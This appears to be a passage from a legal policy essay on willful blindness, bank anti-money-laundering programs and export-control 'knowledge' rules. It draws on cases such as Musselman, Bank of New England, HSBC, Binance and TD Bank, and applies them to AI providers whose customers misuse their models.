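The first part of the test concerns what the defendant actually believed, and usually the only evidence is what the defendant had seen and what other people concluded from it. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit considered such evidence in *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990). Nicholas Janis, a gambler, rented out a house near Chicago that an illegal gambling ring used for taking bets by telephone. Prosecutors called another gambler, Edward Arnold, who had suspected that the ring was using the house after Janis mentioned the tenant and after the ring's telephone number changed to one in that area. Judge Richard Posner held that the jurors could hear Arnold's testimony because Janis knew at least as much as Arnold did and so had probably drawn the same inference.

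The same reasoning would apply to a model provider. If three reviewers read a customer's drafts and all concluded that the customer was a gang, a manager who read the same drafts would find it hard to convince a jury that he thought otherwise.

Courts put no number on "high probability". Both *Jewell* and *Global-Tech* borrow a phrase from the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that a court should find willful blindness only where "it can almost be said that the defendant actually knew". A single automated flag falls far short of that. The filter described earlier flags about 100 honest accounts for every gang, so one flag means roughly a 1% chance that the customer is a gang. If the filter's mistakes were independent, a second flag on the same account would raise the chance to about 50%, and a third to about 99%.

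A filter that wrongly flags a customer once is likely to do it again. A security firm that studies ransomware may trigger the filter every day, and a manager who honestly believes the customer is such a firm is not willfully blind, even after nine flags. But jurors don't have to accept that he believed it, and they may ask whether he ever looked at the customer's website.

### When not asking is enough

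Janis's house stood a short way down a side street off the road he took to work. The government argued that he could easily have driven past to see what his tenants were doing. Posner replied that Janis had failed to be curious, which is different from avoiding the truth. He would have been avoiding it if the house had been on his usual route and he had changed that route so as not to see it. Janis got a new trial because the trial judge should not have given the "ostrich instruction", which tells jurors that they may treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge.

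Posner accepted that avoidance can take place entirely in the mind, through "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". In *United States v. Macias* (2015), the Seventh Circuit complained that this sounded like judges playing psychologist. Macias, a bus-company owner, was paid to move money from the United States to Mexico and claimed not to know that it came from drug sales. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, his role gave him no need or duty to know where the money came from, so there was nothing unnatural about his not asking. The court reversed his drug conspiracy conviction.

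The same court has been harder on people whose work gave them a reason to ask. In the *Inglese* case, reported by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2002), gun sellers faced signs of straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun on behalf of another. One seller testified that he asked nothing more once the person holding the firearm owner's card said the guns were for himself. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Tantchev* (2019) describes a shipper who exported stolen cars in containers his customers had packed and said he had never looked inside. The court upheld the ostrich instruction in both cases, and noted that the shipper had examined goods more closely in another part of his business. A court could make the same comparison if an AI provider reviewed small accounts carefully but exempted its largest one.

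The fullest recent ruling concerns Carrie Musselman, an Illinois chiropractor. Staff at her practice stuck pain-relief devices on patients' ears, and the practice billed Medicare for them under a code for surgically implanted devices. Medicare paid about $6,500 for each device, which cost the practice $500 or less. Six employees questioned the code. Musselman told one of them to stay in his lane and threw away research that another had given her. She did make inquiries, but only with the manufacturer and consultants, including one the manufacturer had sent her to, despite warnings not to rely on vendors for billing advice. A jury convicted her of fraud, and she received 20 months in prison.

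Musselman argued on appeal that someone who makes inquiries is not hiding from the truth. The Seventh Circuit answered that defendants can't protect themselves with steps that are "obviously not going to produce real answers" (opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman*, 2026). Musselman could have asked Medicare, or a certified coder with no stake in the answer. The judges accepted that defendants don't have to pursue every possible inquiry, but held that an owner who oversaw the billing had a heightened obligation to investigate. They took that idea from *United States v. William Mikaitis* (2022), in which prosecutors accused a doctor of lending his name to a weight-loss clinic that illegally distributed drugs.

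These decisions are hard to reconcile with the word "actions" in *Global-Tech*, because the court treated a failure to ask as equivalent to an action. But Musselman had done more than keep quiet, and the appeals court deferred to the trial judge, who had called the instruction a "close call". The safest reading is that failing to ask counts as an action when the question is obvious and asking it is a normal part of the person's role. An AI provider's head of trust and safety, whose job is to investigate misuse, is therefore more exposed than an accountant who notices an odd invoice. A statutory duty to inquire would strengthen the case further, and the export rules include willful avoidance of facts in their definition of knowledge.

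### When the defendant is a company

Musselman ran her own practice, so the jury had to consider only one person's state of mind. At a large provider, one employee may suspect misuse while another controls the logs. Prosecutors who want to combine what the two employees knew rely on *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a First Circuit decision about cash withdrawals.

Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it had received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers on trial with it.

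The First Circuit approved two jury instructions that made this possible. The first told the jurors to add up what employees knew, so that if one knew part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The second let them find that the bank had acted willfully if its failure to report came from "flagrant organizational indifference". The jurors were to consider how the bank had taught its staff the law, checked their compliance and responded to warnings.

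Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, argue that the ruling supports pooling less than its reputation suggests. The First Circuit also had evidence that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". With one employee who both knew and intended the violation, the court didn't need to pool anything. (The jury had, awkwardly, acquitted that same teller.)

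Several courts have refused to go as far as the First Circuit's language allows. In a 2010 case about false claims for government money, the appeals court for the District of Columbia would not let a plaintiff prove a guilty mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by different officials. A federal court in New York held in 1988 that a company does not necessarily have a culpable state of mind when no single employee has one. When prosecutors charged the utility Pacific Gas and Electric with willful safety violations, the judge let them rely on employees' collective conduct to obtain the indictment. At trial, however, the judge told the jury that it could find willfulness only if a particular employee had acted willfully.

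The Justice Department has also become more cautious. In June 2025 Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said foreign-bribery cases should focus on individuals' misconduct rather than on collective knowledge.

Pooling fits willful blindness particularly badly because both parts of the test concern someone's state of mind. Suppose a reviewer at a provider is nearly sure that a customer is a gang, and an engineer who has never heard of the customer deletes its logs to save on storage. Pooling would attribute both the suspicion and the deletion to the company, but nobody there has tried to avoid learning anything. Courts that reject pooling would probably not call this willful blindness, which seems right.

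The analysis changes if a manager keeps reviewers away from the sales team so that the reviewers' suspicions never reach anyone who could close an account. Nyquist and colleagues report that courts are reluctant to let companies escape liability by deliberately compartmentalizing what they know. But a manager who set up the separation before any particular customer came under suspicion may have believed only that some customers were criminals. That belief may not be enough for claims that require knowledge of a specific customer's crime.

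The instruction on flagrant indifference makes a case easier for prosecutors to prove, but it applies in fewer cases. The First Circuit took it from cases where a regulatory statute imposed a duty and "willfully" could mean disregarding that duty. Where a law requires knowledge of a fact, *Global-Tech* rules out indifference as a substitute.

### The evidence that counts

Investigators seldom find an email in which a manager admits to avoiding the truth, so they look at what changed in how information moved through the company and who ordered the changes. The table lists evidence from the cases. It also lists three kinds of evidence that an AI provider might generate, to which the same reasoning applies: a cancelled review, an order not to write things down, and a changed retention setting.

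| Evidence | Why it matters | What may explain it innocently |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored warnings | They show what the manager had reason to believe, as with Musselman's six employees | The manager investigated and had good grounds to disagree |
| A cancelled review | It is a deliberate step, if the person who cancelled it expected bad news | A budget cut ended many reviews at once |
| An order not to write things down | It keeps a suspicion from reaching others | A lawyer asked staff to report by phone so that legal advice stayed confidential |
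| A changed retention setting | It resembles Posner's changed commute, because it stops information that would have arrived | A privacy law or a contract required it, or the company had planned it before the warning |
| Facts withheld from an adviser | Pentalpha's lawyer could not give a useful answer without them | The adviser's question did not depend on them |
| An inquiry to someone with a stake in the answer | Musselman relied on a manufacturer that profited from the code | No independent source was available |
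| Inaction after an official warning | It can reveal the company's attitude at the time of the offense | The company was still checking the facts |

The last row comes from *Bank of New England*. The First Circuit allowed jurors to consider how little the bank did after investigators contacted it in August 1984, even though the charges covered only earlier withdrawals. How a provider handles its first subpoena may therefore become evidence about what the provider knew in the months before the subpoena arrived.

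An order not to write things down can prove actual knowledge rather than just willful blindness. A manager who tells staff to keep a gang's name out of the ticketing system may already know what the gang does and want no record of it. A prosecutor who can prove that the manager knew does not need the ostrich instruction. Deleting records to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime.

Timing is often the best way to tell these explanations apart. A change to data retention looks innocent if it was already in a January privacy plan when a warning arrived in March, but suspicious if the manager who received the warning ordered it two days later.

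### Is contrived ignorance as bad as knowledge?

The willful blindness doctrine rests largely on the claim that avoiding knowledge is as blameworthy as having it. Justice Kennedy doubted this in *Global-Tech*, asking whether a lawyer who knowingly presents a client's perjury is no worse than one who avoids finding out whether the client is lying. A defense lawyer may have a respectable reason not to ask, since even a guilty client is entitled to a defense.

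The legal philosopher David Luban, whose 1999 article "Contrived Ignorance" Kennedy cited, distinguishes foxes from ostriches. A fox wants the scheme to go ahead and arranges not to know about it so he can deny it later. An ostrich can't bear to find out, and might well stop if someone forced him to look. The fox seems at least as bad as a person who knows, because he would do the same thing with full knowledge and has also prepared an alibi. The ostrich seems less bad, but the legal test treats them alike, since both believe the fact is highly probable and both take steps to avoid confirming it.

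In 1994, Douglas Husak and Craig Callender argued that willful ignorance is not always as culpable as knowledge. Even where it is, they argued, courts should not convict people who didn't know under a statute that says "knowingly", because citizens are entitled to have courts apply the crimes that legislators wrote. Kennedy had made much the same point in *Jewell*. In *Global-Tech*, he proposed instead treating avoidance as evidence from which jurors may infer actual knowledge. The *Jewell* majority had already rejected that solution, because some couriers can truthfully testify that they never knew what was in the car, and an honest jury would have to acquit them.

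In his 2019 book *Criminally Ignorant*, Alexander Sarch argues that willful ignorance deserves the same treatment as knowledge only when the failure to find out is a serious enough breach of a duty to inform oneself. This view explains the Seventh Circuit's decisions well, in which Macias had no duty to ask about the money and Musselman had a strong duty to ask about the billing code. It also allows for good reasons not to know, such as protecting a patient's privacy. Such reasons are not an explicit part of the *Global-Tech* test, but a company can raise them by showing that it acted for some purpose other than avoiding the fact.

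The objection about statutory wording is harder to answer, but legislators could meet it by defining knowledge to include willful blindness. The claim that willful blindness is as blameworthy as knowledge is false as a general rule. It is fairly convincing for a company that sets out to be able to deny what its customers do, and whose policy covers all of them, present and future.

### Three providers and one gang

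Suppose three AI providers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each sell the same extortion gang access to their AI systems. Each is accused under a law that applies only if the provider knew what the gang was doing.

At Alder, a reviewer emails the head of operations on a Monday that one account has drafted three ransom notes naming real companies. He replies "noted", and on Wednesday orders engineers to switch off logging for that account. The email is strong evidence that he believed the customer was probably a gang, and switching off the logs is a deliberate action. The same person meets both parts of the test, so a prosecutor doesn't need to combine what different employees knew. Alder's best defense would be a document showing that it had scheduled the change before Monday for some other reason. Even that might not be enough, because the reviewer had read the notes as part of her job, and a court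 may treat her actual knowledge as the company's.

Birch has never kept logs. Its first clients were hospitals, whose contracts barred it from storing anything their doctors typed, and it built its whole service that way. The gang signed up later under the name of a billing company. Birch knows in general that a service without logs may attract criminals, but nobody there suspected this customer, so the first part of the test is not met. The second part is not met either, because Birch chose its design to protect patients, before there was any misuse to avoid learning about.

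Birch's position changes if a victim's lawyer sends it a ransom note and evidence tying the note to the account. Someone at Birch may now believe that the customer is very probably a gang. Birch can't recover logs it never kept, but it can question the customer, check who pays the bills and start logging that account, since it doesn't belong to a hospital. If the manager who reads the letter forbids all of this, the hospital contracts no longer explain the decision.

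Cedar keeps logs and runs a filter that produces 4,000 alerts a week, of which its two reviewers can read 400. The gang's account sets off nine alerts. If the reviewers pick alerts at random, the chance that they miss all nine is about 39% (0.9^9), so somebody more likely than not read at least one. Investigators should start by finding out whether anyone did. A reviewer who read a ransom note may have had actual knowledge, which would make willful blindness irrelevant.

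If nobody read any of the alerts, Cedar probably meets neither part of the test for willful blindness. No employee had formed a belief about the account, and hiring too few reviewers is ordinarily carelessness, for which a victim might sue in negligence. Even a court that pools employees' knowledge would find no knowledge to combine, unless it accepted Perrier's proposal to count a company's detection systems as part of what it knows.

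A different email could change that result. Suppose the head of safety tells Cedar's chief executive that the unread alerts include several linking one customer to ransom notes, and asks for money to hire four more reviewers. The chief executive refuses, writing, "If we read them, we'll have to do something about them." Staffing is unchanged, but the chief executive now has a reason to suspect a particular customer and has chosen, in writing, not to find out.

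## Identifying customers and monitoring accounts: the rules for banks

Willful blindness is hard to prove because it depends on what somebody believed about a particular customer. The Bank Secrecy Act, a much-amended 1970 law, avoids much of this difficulty by requiring US banks to run a program for identifying customers and noticing when their money looks criminal. Willfully failing to run one is a crime, even if no criminal ever opens an account at the bank.

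Investigators can therefore rely on evidence that executives knew the bank's system for catching money launderers didn't work and left it that way. They don't have to show that the executives knew about a particular launderer.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, can impose civil penalties for willful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), which concerns the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, explains that reckless disregard or willful blindness is enough to make a violation willful, and that the company need not have known it was breaking the Act. But in a criminal case, prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

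### From opening an account to filing a report

Suppose the ransomware gang sets up a consulting company and applies for a business account to receive its takings. The bank must first identify the company and, under a rule in force since 2018, anyone who owns 25% or more of it and someone who controls it (Gayed, 2026, *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*). The gang can easily avoid the ownership test by giving five members 20% each, so that the bank learns only the name of whoever they put forward as the manager.

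Congress required companies to report their owners to FinCEN so that banks could check these answers against its database. But in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks had hoped to use the database for their own checks.

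Next, the bank rates the customer's risk. It may put a consultancy with a few local clients in the lowest tier and a currency dealer in the highest. The tier can determine how closely the bank watches the account.

Monitoring at a large bank is mostly automatic. Software checks transactions against rules called "scenarios", such as "more than a set amount of cash in five days", and produces an alert when one matches. An analyst then decides whether the activity is suspicious. Separately, the bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days and name the person who carried it out. The Bank of New England neglected to file these reports.

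If the analyst can't explain the activity, the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report. The wording of the trigger, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers transactions of at least $5,000 where the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise its origin.
- The customer is trying to evade the Act's requirements.
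- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts".

The last of these does the most to prevent a bank from using ignorance as a defense. Suppose the gang's consultancy told the bank to expect $20,000 a month, then received $300,000 from three hospitals in a week and wired it abroad the same day. The bank must report this if it has reviewed the information it has and still can't explain the money, even if nobody there has concluded that the customer is a ransomware gang.

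Other reporting thresholds apply in some cases. According to the FFIEC's guidance for bank examiners, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank must report crimes by its own insiders whatever the amount, and crimes involving $25,000 or more even if it has no suspect. The general threshold for money transmitters is $2,000.

The bank has 30 days from first detecting the relevant facts to file the report, or 60 if it needs the time to identify a suspect. If the laundering is still going on, it must also telephone the authorities immediately. It must keep a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years.

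Nobody at the bank may tell the customer about the report, or disclose anything that would reveal that it exists. Many banks took this to mean they should tell the customer nothing. In September 2026, FinCEN and the banking agencies tried to correct that with the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. Under the statement, a bank may discuss the underlying transactions, ask where money came from, and explain that it is closing an account over suspected fraud.

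In return, an American bank and its staff are immune from lawsuits over the report, including suits for not telling the customer. Appeals courts disagree about whether the bank and its staff must have reported in good faith to get this immunity. It doesn't cover what the bank does with the account afterwards, and the bank has to decide for itself whether to keep the customer. In Britain, a bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent, and has a defense to a laundering charge if it gets it.

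### HSBC and Binance

Between 2006 and 2009, HSBC's American bank put Mexico in its lowest risk category, despite years of official warnings about drug money in Mexican banks. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC accepted as accurate, the bank had also "knowingly set the thresholds" so that its software generally skipped wire transfers from customers in low-risk and medium-risk countries. More than $200 trillion in transfers went unreviewed, including $670 billion from HSBC's own Mexican affiliate. At least $881 million of drug money passed through the bank undetected.

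The alerts that the software did produce went to four employees, who had to get through 13,000 to 15,000 a month. That works out at roughly three minutes per alert if they did nothing else all day. (HSBC later had about 430 people on this work.)

The parent company's senior executives knew about serious failings at the Mexican affiliate, but nobody told the American bank until 2010. When its top compliance officer asked why, the group's head of compliance answered that HSBC did not "air the dirty linen of one affiliate with another". In an ordinary prosecution, lawyers could have disputed whose knowledge counted. But the American bank had its own duty to check its foreign affiliates, and it had a written policy of not doing so.

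For years, Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, let anyone open an account and trade with only an email address, according to the Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. One compliance employee suggested a banner telling people who found it hard to launder drug money elsewhere to "come to binance we got cake for you". The exchange never filed a suspicious activity report.

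FinCEN's order goes further than the guilty plea, and Binance neither admits nor denies the additional findings. FinCEN found that senior management's policy was never to report, and that the chief compliance officer once told his team to leave alone some accounts linked to ransomware proceeds because they belonged to a valuable client. It also found that a money-laundering service moved more than $40 million by keeping its transactions at or just under two bitcoin, the limit for customers who hadn't identified themselves.

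### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had a compliance officer, written policies and monitoring software. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank agreed to in October 2024, acknowledges that this program looked adequate on paper. But the software did not monitor domestic electronic transfers, most checks and many other payments. From January 2018 to April 2024, this left unmonitored 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3 trillion. Employees repeatedly proposed filling the gap, and managers turned them down.

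The main reason was cost. Senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", which meant that no department's budget was to grow. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering program in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 the executive in charge of the program wrote of a "historical underspend" on compliance, but the budget stayed roughly flat. Between 2014 and 2022 the bank added no monitoring scenarios and removed at least nine.

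Some of the monitoring was almost useless. After the bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, it added Zelle payments to two existing scenarios, which flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days. Personal customers could send no more than $10,000 by Zelle in thirty days, so in practice their payments couldn't reach these thresholds. Executives told the bank's regulator in 2021 that the bank had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

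Three laundering networks moved about $670 million through the bank. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, whom branch staff knew as David. He deposited cash, sometimes millions of dollars in a day, in accounts under other people's names, and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. When one branch employee asked how this wasn't money laundering, a back-office colleague replied, "oh it 100% is." In 2020, an executive was the only recipient of regular reports that singled out companies in Sze's network, but she didn't read them carefully because she assumed that others were getting them too.

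Branch staff sent internal warnings about David. The understaffed team that handled them told branches they needn't send more about the same customers, and several employees concluded that the bank was comfortable with the activity. The bank eventually filed suspicious activity reports on the network but left David out of them.

A second network, posing as a jewelry business, deposited over $122 million in cash without triggering any automated alerts on its main account. The bank had switched off the relevant scenario in 2011, intending to adjust it and turn it back on. If it had done so, the scenario would have produced about 161 alerts. In the third scheme, five employees took bribes to open accounts and issue debit cards, which launderers used to withdraw about $39 million in Colombia.

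Even after TD decided to drop customers, it took nearly four months on average to close their accounts. These customers moved another $5.16 billion in the meantime.

The bank's staff knew the program was weak. A manager who was asked in 2021 what "the bad guys" thought of it answered, "Easy target". Other employees joked about the bank's slogan, "America's Most Convenient Bank".

TD's holding company and bank pleaded guilty and agreed to a fine of about $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of about $452 million. FinCEN's penalty brought the total to around $3 billion. White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea* (2024) reports that regulators also capped the bank's assets. ABA Banking Journal (2024) lists five years' probation and independent monitorships of three and four years.

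### What the three companies admitted to

| Company | Admitted offenses | Mental state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, 2012 | No effective program; no checks on foreign affiliates; breaking sanctions | Willful for the program and the checks; knowing and willful for sanctions | Deferred prosecution; $1.256 billion forfeited and $665 million in civil penalties |
| Binance, 2023 | No effective program; operating unregistered; breaking sanctions | Willful | Guilty plea; $4.3 billion |
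| TD Bank, 2024 | No adequate program; inaccurate cash reports; conspiracy to do both and to launder money | Willful for the program; knowing for the cash reports | Guilty pleas; about $1.9 billion, in a total of about $3 billion |

The HSBC penalties are from Corporate Crime Reporter's *HSBC to Pay $1.9 Billion, Gets Monitor and Prosecution Deferred*. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

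All three cases centered on a failed program. Only TD admitted to conspiring to launder money, and that charge probably rests on what the five bribed employees knew, which the law attributes to the bank. For the other charges, prosecutors relied on what executives knew about their banks' controls. Cedar, the imaginary AI provider with a backlog of unread alerts, was probably just careless, but a bank whose executives knew about a similar backlog and refused to pay for more staff could be committing a crime.

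### Does the system catch criminals?

FinCEN counted about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its review of the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. It is hard to say how many were useful. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). These institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, so around 96% of alerts did not result in a report, assuming each report came from a single alert. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports prompted a follow-up from law enforcement.

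That 4% probably understates the value of the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) and estimated that 72% of those staff had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But most of the reports could still go unopened, even if most investigators find the database useful.

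Banks have good reason to file too many reports, because regulators punish them for failing to report and hardly ever for filing useless ones. The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that if the fines are high enough, banks will report almost everything, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter.

This caution also hurts lawful customers. For *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), the Government Accountability Office surveyed banks along the US border with Mexico and estimated that 80% had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk. Some of those customers were surely criminals, but the same share of banks had limited or refused accounts for whole categories of risky customers because serving them drew more attention from regulators. A cash-heavy business, such as a produce importer, can do little about that attention.

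The TD case has some of the better evidence that the controls work. David tried many banks and put most of his money through TD because its procedures were the most permissive. TD's managers acknowledged in 2019 that other banks' safeguards were driving the Colombian launderers to TD. So decent monitoring pushes criminals out of a bank, though some of them move to one with weaker monitoring.

### Looser rules since 2025

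US regulators have accepted much of the complaint about paperwork. In 2025 they confirmed that a bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file a report, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. This saves work, but a careful bank will probably keep writing short notes, because a note written at the time is the best proof that an analyst looked at an alert and honestly thought it innocent.

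In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again every time the company opens another account. A November 2026 proposal would make this change permanent. Banks would still have to check again if they had reason to doubt the earlier information or if their own risk procedures required it. Gayed reports that comments are due by January 19, 2027.

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would limit enforcement against banks that have properly established an anti-money-laundering program. Their regulators could take certain enforcement actions only over the most serious failures in running the program (FinCEN 2026). The program would still need internal controls, independent testing, training and a compliance officer based in the United States, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). The Federal Reserve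 proposed matching rules in July. As of late November, FinCEN had not issued a final rule.

Regulators would almost certainly still have caught TD under this standard, since ignoring 92% of transactions is a serious failure. A bank with good policies and a smaller gap is a harder case, and the proposal makes it safer for such a bank to leave the gap unfixed to save money. Enforcement has continued in the meantime. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Act.

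### What AI providers can borrow

No US law imposes a general duty of this kind on AI providers, but they can still copy parts of the banks' system. The failures above show which details matter.

Risk tiers would let a provider do little more than automated screening on a hobbyist's account and look much harder at a reseller with thousands of customers of its own. HSBC's treatment of Mexico shows why sales staff shouldn't set the tiers, and why somebody has to move a customer to a higher tier when the evidence changes.

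Independent testing would also work well for AI providers. Banks are supposed to sample transactions just below their alert thresholds to find out what the software is missing, but TD did this for only one of its roughly 40 scenarios between 2018 and 2022. A provider could do the same with conversations its filter almost flagged. If testers read 1,000 of 200,000 such conversations and find three serious cases of misuse, the filter is probably missing about 600 cases.

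A responsible officer needs authority as well as the title. TD's officer needed her superior's approval for her annual budget and every hire, and believed that she did not supervise the monitoring technology. At an AI provider, the equivalent person should control the filter's settings and be able to appeal to the board if a budget request is refused.

Giving AI providers broad legal protection for reporting misuse would require legislation. Companies that report child sexual abuse material already have some protection, but a provider that reports a suspected extortionist to the police has no immunity as broad as a bank's. Legislators who granted such immunity would also have to discourage useless reports, or providers would file too many of them, as banks do.

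Other parts of the system depend on a dollar meaning the same thing at every bank. This lets regulators set a threshold of $10,000 and lets software add up a customer's deposits. Prompts can't be added up this way, because one request for a convincing ransom note may be worse than 10,000 requests for ordinary code. The same request may also come from a gang or from a company training its staff to recognize extortion.

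Banks also all report to FinCEN, which can find patterns that no single bank could see. Morrison Foerster notes that in September 2026 FinCEN linked 33,904 reports, covering about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity, to suspected cryptocurrency investment scams. AI providers have no equivalent body, so if the gang writes its ransom notes with one company's model and its malware with another's, each provider sees only half of the scheme.

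## Resolving warning signs before a sale: the rules for exporters

The Export Administration Regulations govern most commercial goods, software and technology leaving the United States. They focus on what happens before the sale because a server is hard to get back once it has left the country, whereas a bank can report a suspicious customer and keep the account open while the authorities decide what to do. An exporter who sees a red flag must look into it, and one who ships without doing so risks being treated as having known the truth.

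The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Many violations require no mental state. If a company ships a controlled item without the necessary license, BIS can impose a civil penalty even if everyone at the company thought the sale was legal. Knowledge matters mainly for rules that depend on what the customer will do with the item, and for the ban on dealing in goods involved in a violation. A criminal conviction requires willfulness.

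### What counts as knowledge

BIS defines knowledge of a fact to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from an exporter's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts". According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog, this wording has been in the export rules since 1996 and in the law against bribing foreign officials since 1988. The blog says the underlying question is what the exporter really thought was happening.

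The Supreme Court used the same phrase, "high probability", in its test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech*, but the two standards differ in other ways:

| Point | Export rules | Willful blindness in criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of certainty | Awareness of a high probability | Belief in a high probability |
| Avoiding the truth | One kind of evidence that the person was aware | A separate requirement, met only by deliberate actions |
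| Ignoring known facts | Also evidence that the person was aware | Not enough without deliberate avoidance |
| Future events | Covered | Not covered by the *Model Penal Code*'s version, which is limited to existing facts |
| Honest belief that nothing is wrong | No express exception, though it is evidence against awareness | A defense |

The biggest practical difference between the export rules and criminal willful blindness is how they treat avoidance. Suppose a salesman sees that a customer's delivery address is a freight company's warehouse, thinks the goods are probably going to China, and ships them without raising it with anyone. A criminal court might hesitate to call him willfully blind, because he took no obvious step to avoid learning anything. But BIS can infer knowledge from his ignoring what he saw.

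The inclusion of future events matters too, because diversion (sending goods on to a forbidden user or country) usually happens after the sale.

The definition of "knowledge" lists "reason to know" as another way of saying the same thing rather than as a lower standard, so an exporter who carelessly failed to notice anything doesn't clearly fall within it. In 2004 BIS proposed a new definition that would have added a reasonable-person standard and replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not", but it never adopted the change.

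### Notice, ask, decide

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* sets out how a company should behave under this definition. By its own terms the guidance doesn't change or interpret the regulations, but a company that ignores it will struggle to explain why. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Look for anything abnormal about the order, the customer or the destination.
2. If nothing is abnormal, rely on what the customer has said. There is no general duty to check it. If there is a red flag, ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination.
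3. Don't cut off information that would normally reach the company.
4. Make sure that what employees notice reaches a responsible senior official.
5. After asking, look at all the information again and decide whether there is an innocent explanation for the flag.
6. If doubts remain, either refuse the sale or give BIS all the relevant information, usually in a license application, and wait.

The guidance includes 29 numbered red flags, one of them currently suspended. The older ones are mostly common sense about how people buy things:

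- "A small bakery places an order for several sophisticated lasers." The product doesn't suit the buyer's business, so somebody else may be the real user.
- The customer declines routine installation or training. An engineer who visited would see where the machine was.
- The customer doesn't know how the product performs but still wants it. Whoever chose it may be staying out of sight.
- A freight forwarder is the final destination. Forwarders move goods for other people and have little use for a semiconductor tool of their own.
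- A new customer shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign companies that need a license to receive specified US goods. The listed company may have reopened under another name.

None of these warning signs proves that a crime is coming. The bakery might have a legitimate use for its order, such as engraving cakes. But each sign raises an obvious question that an honest customer should be able to answer easily.

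The third step is the ban on what BIS calls self-blinding. BIS gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where a product will go. It warns that such a policy won't protect the company and would usually count as an aggravating factor when BIS sets a penalty.

The fourth step makes it risky to keep people who notice misuse apart from people who approve sales. BIS says it can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, and that failing to get such knowledge to senior officials "could be regarded as a form of self-blinding". On that view, the AI provider whose reviewer wrote "looks bad" in a ticket that nobody in sales opened could be treated as knowing what the reviewer knew, even if it never meant to separate reviewers from sales staff.

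### When the regulator creates the knowledge

General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to sell, move, finance, store or service an item covered by the export rules while knowing that someone has broken those rules with it or is about to. An engineer who updates a server after learning that smugglers took it to China can violate this prohibition without wanting to help them. So the prohibition covers people who know about a violation but are indifferent to it, an attitude the Supreme Court excused in *Cox*.

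BIS may also treat a bank as having knowledge if the bank finances a transaction despite red flags, according to the law firm Davis Polk. BIS recommends that banks compare their customers, and sometimes their customers' customers, with lists of companies that have shipped certain high-priority goods to Russia since 2023.

Other controls depend on the end use. An ordinary industrial pump may not need a license for most countries, but the exporter needs one if it knows the pump is going to a chemical weapons plant. BIS took a similar approach in a May 2025 policy statement on training AI models and in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

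BIS sometimes settles the question of knowledge by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The letter formally notifies the company that it needs a license to ship to a specific customer (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). After that, the company's opinion of the customer no longer matters. Letters can also cover products. In 2022 the government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a license to send its A100 and H100 chips to China.

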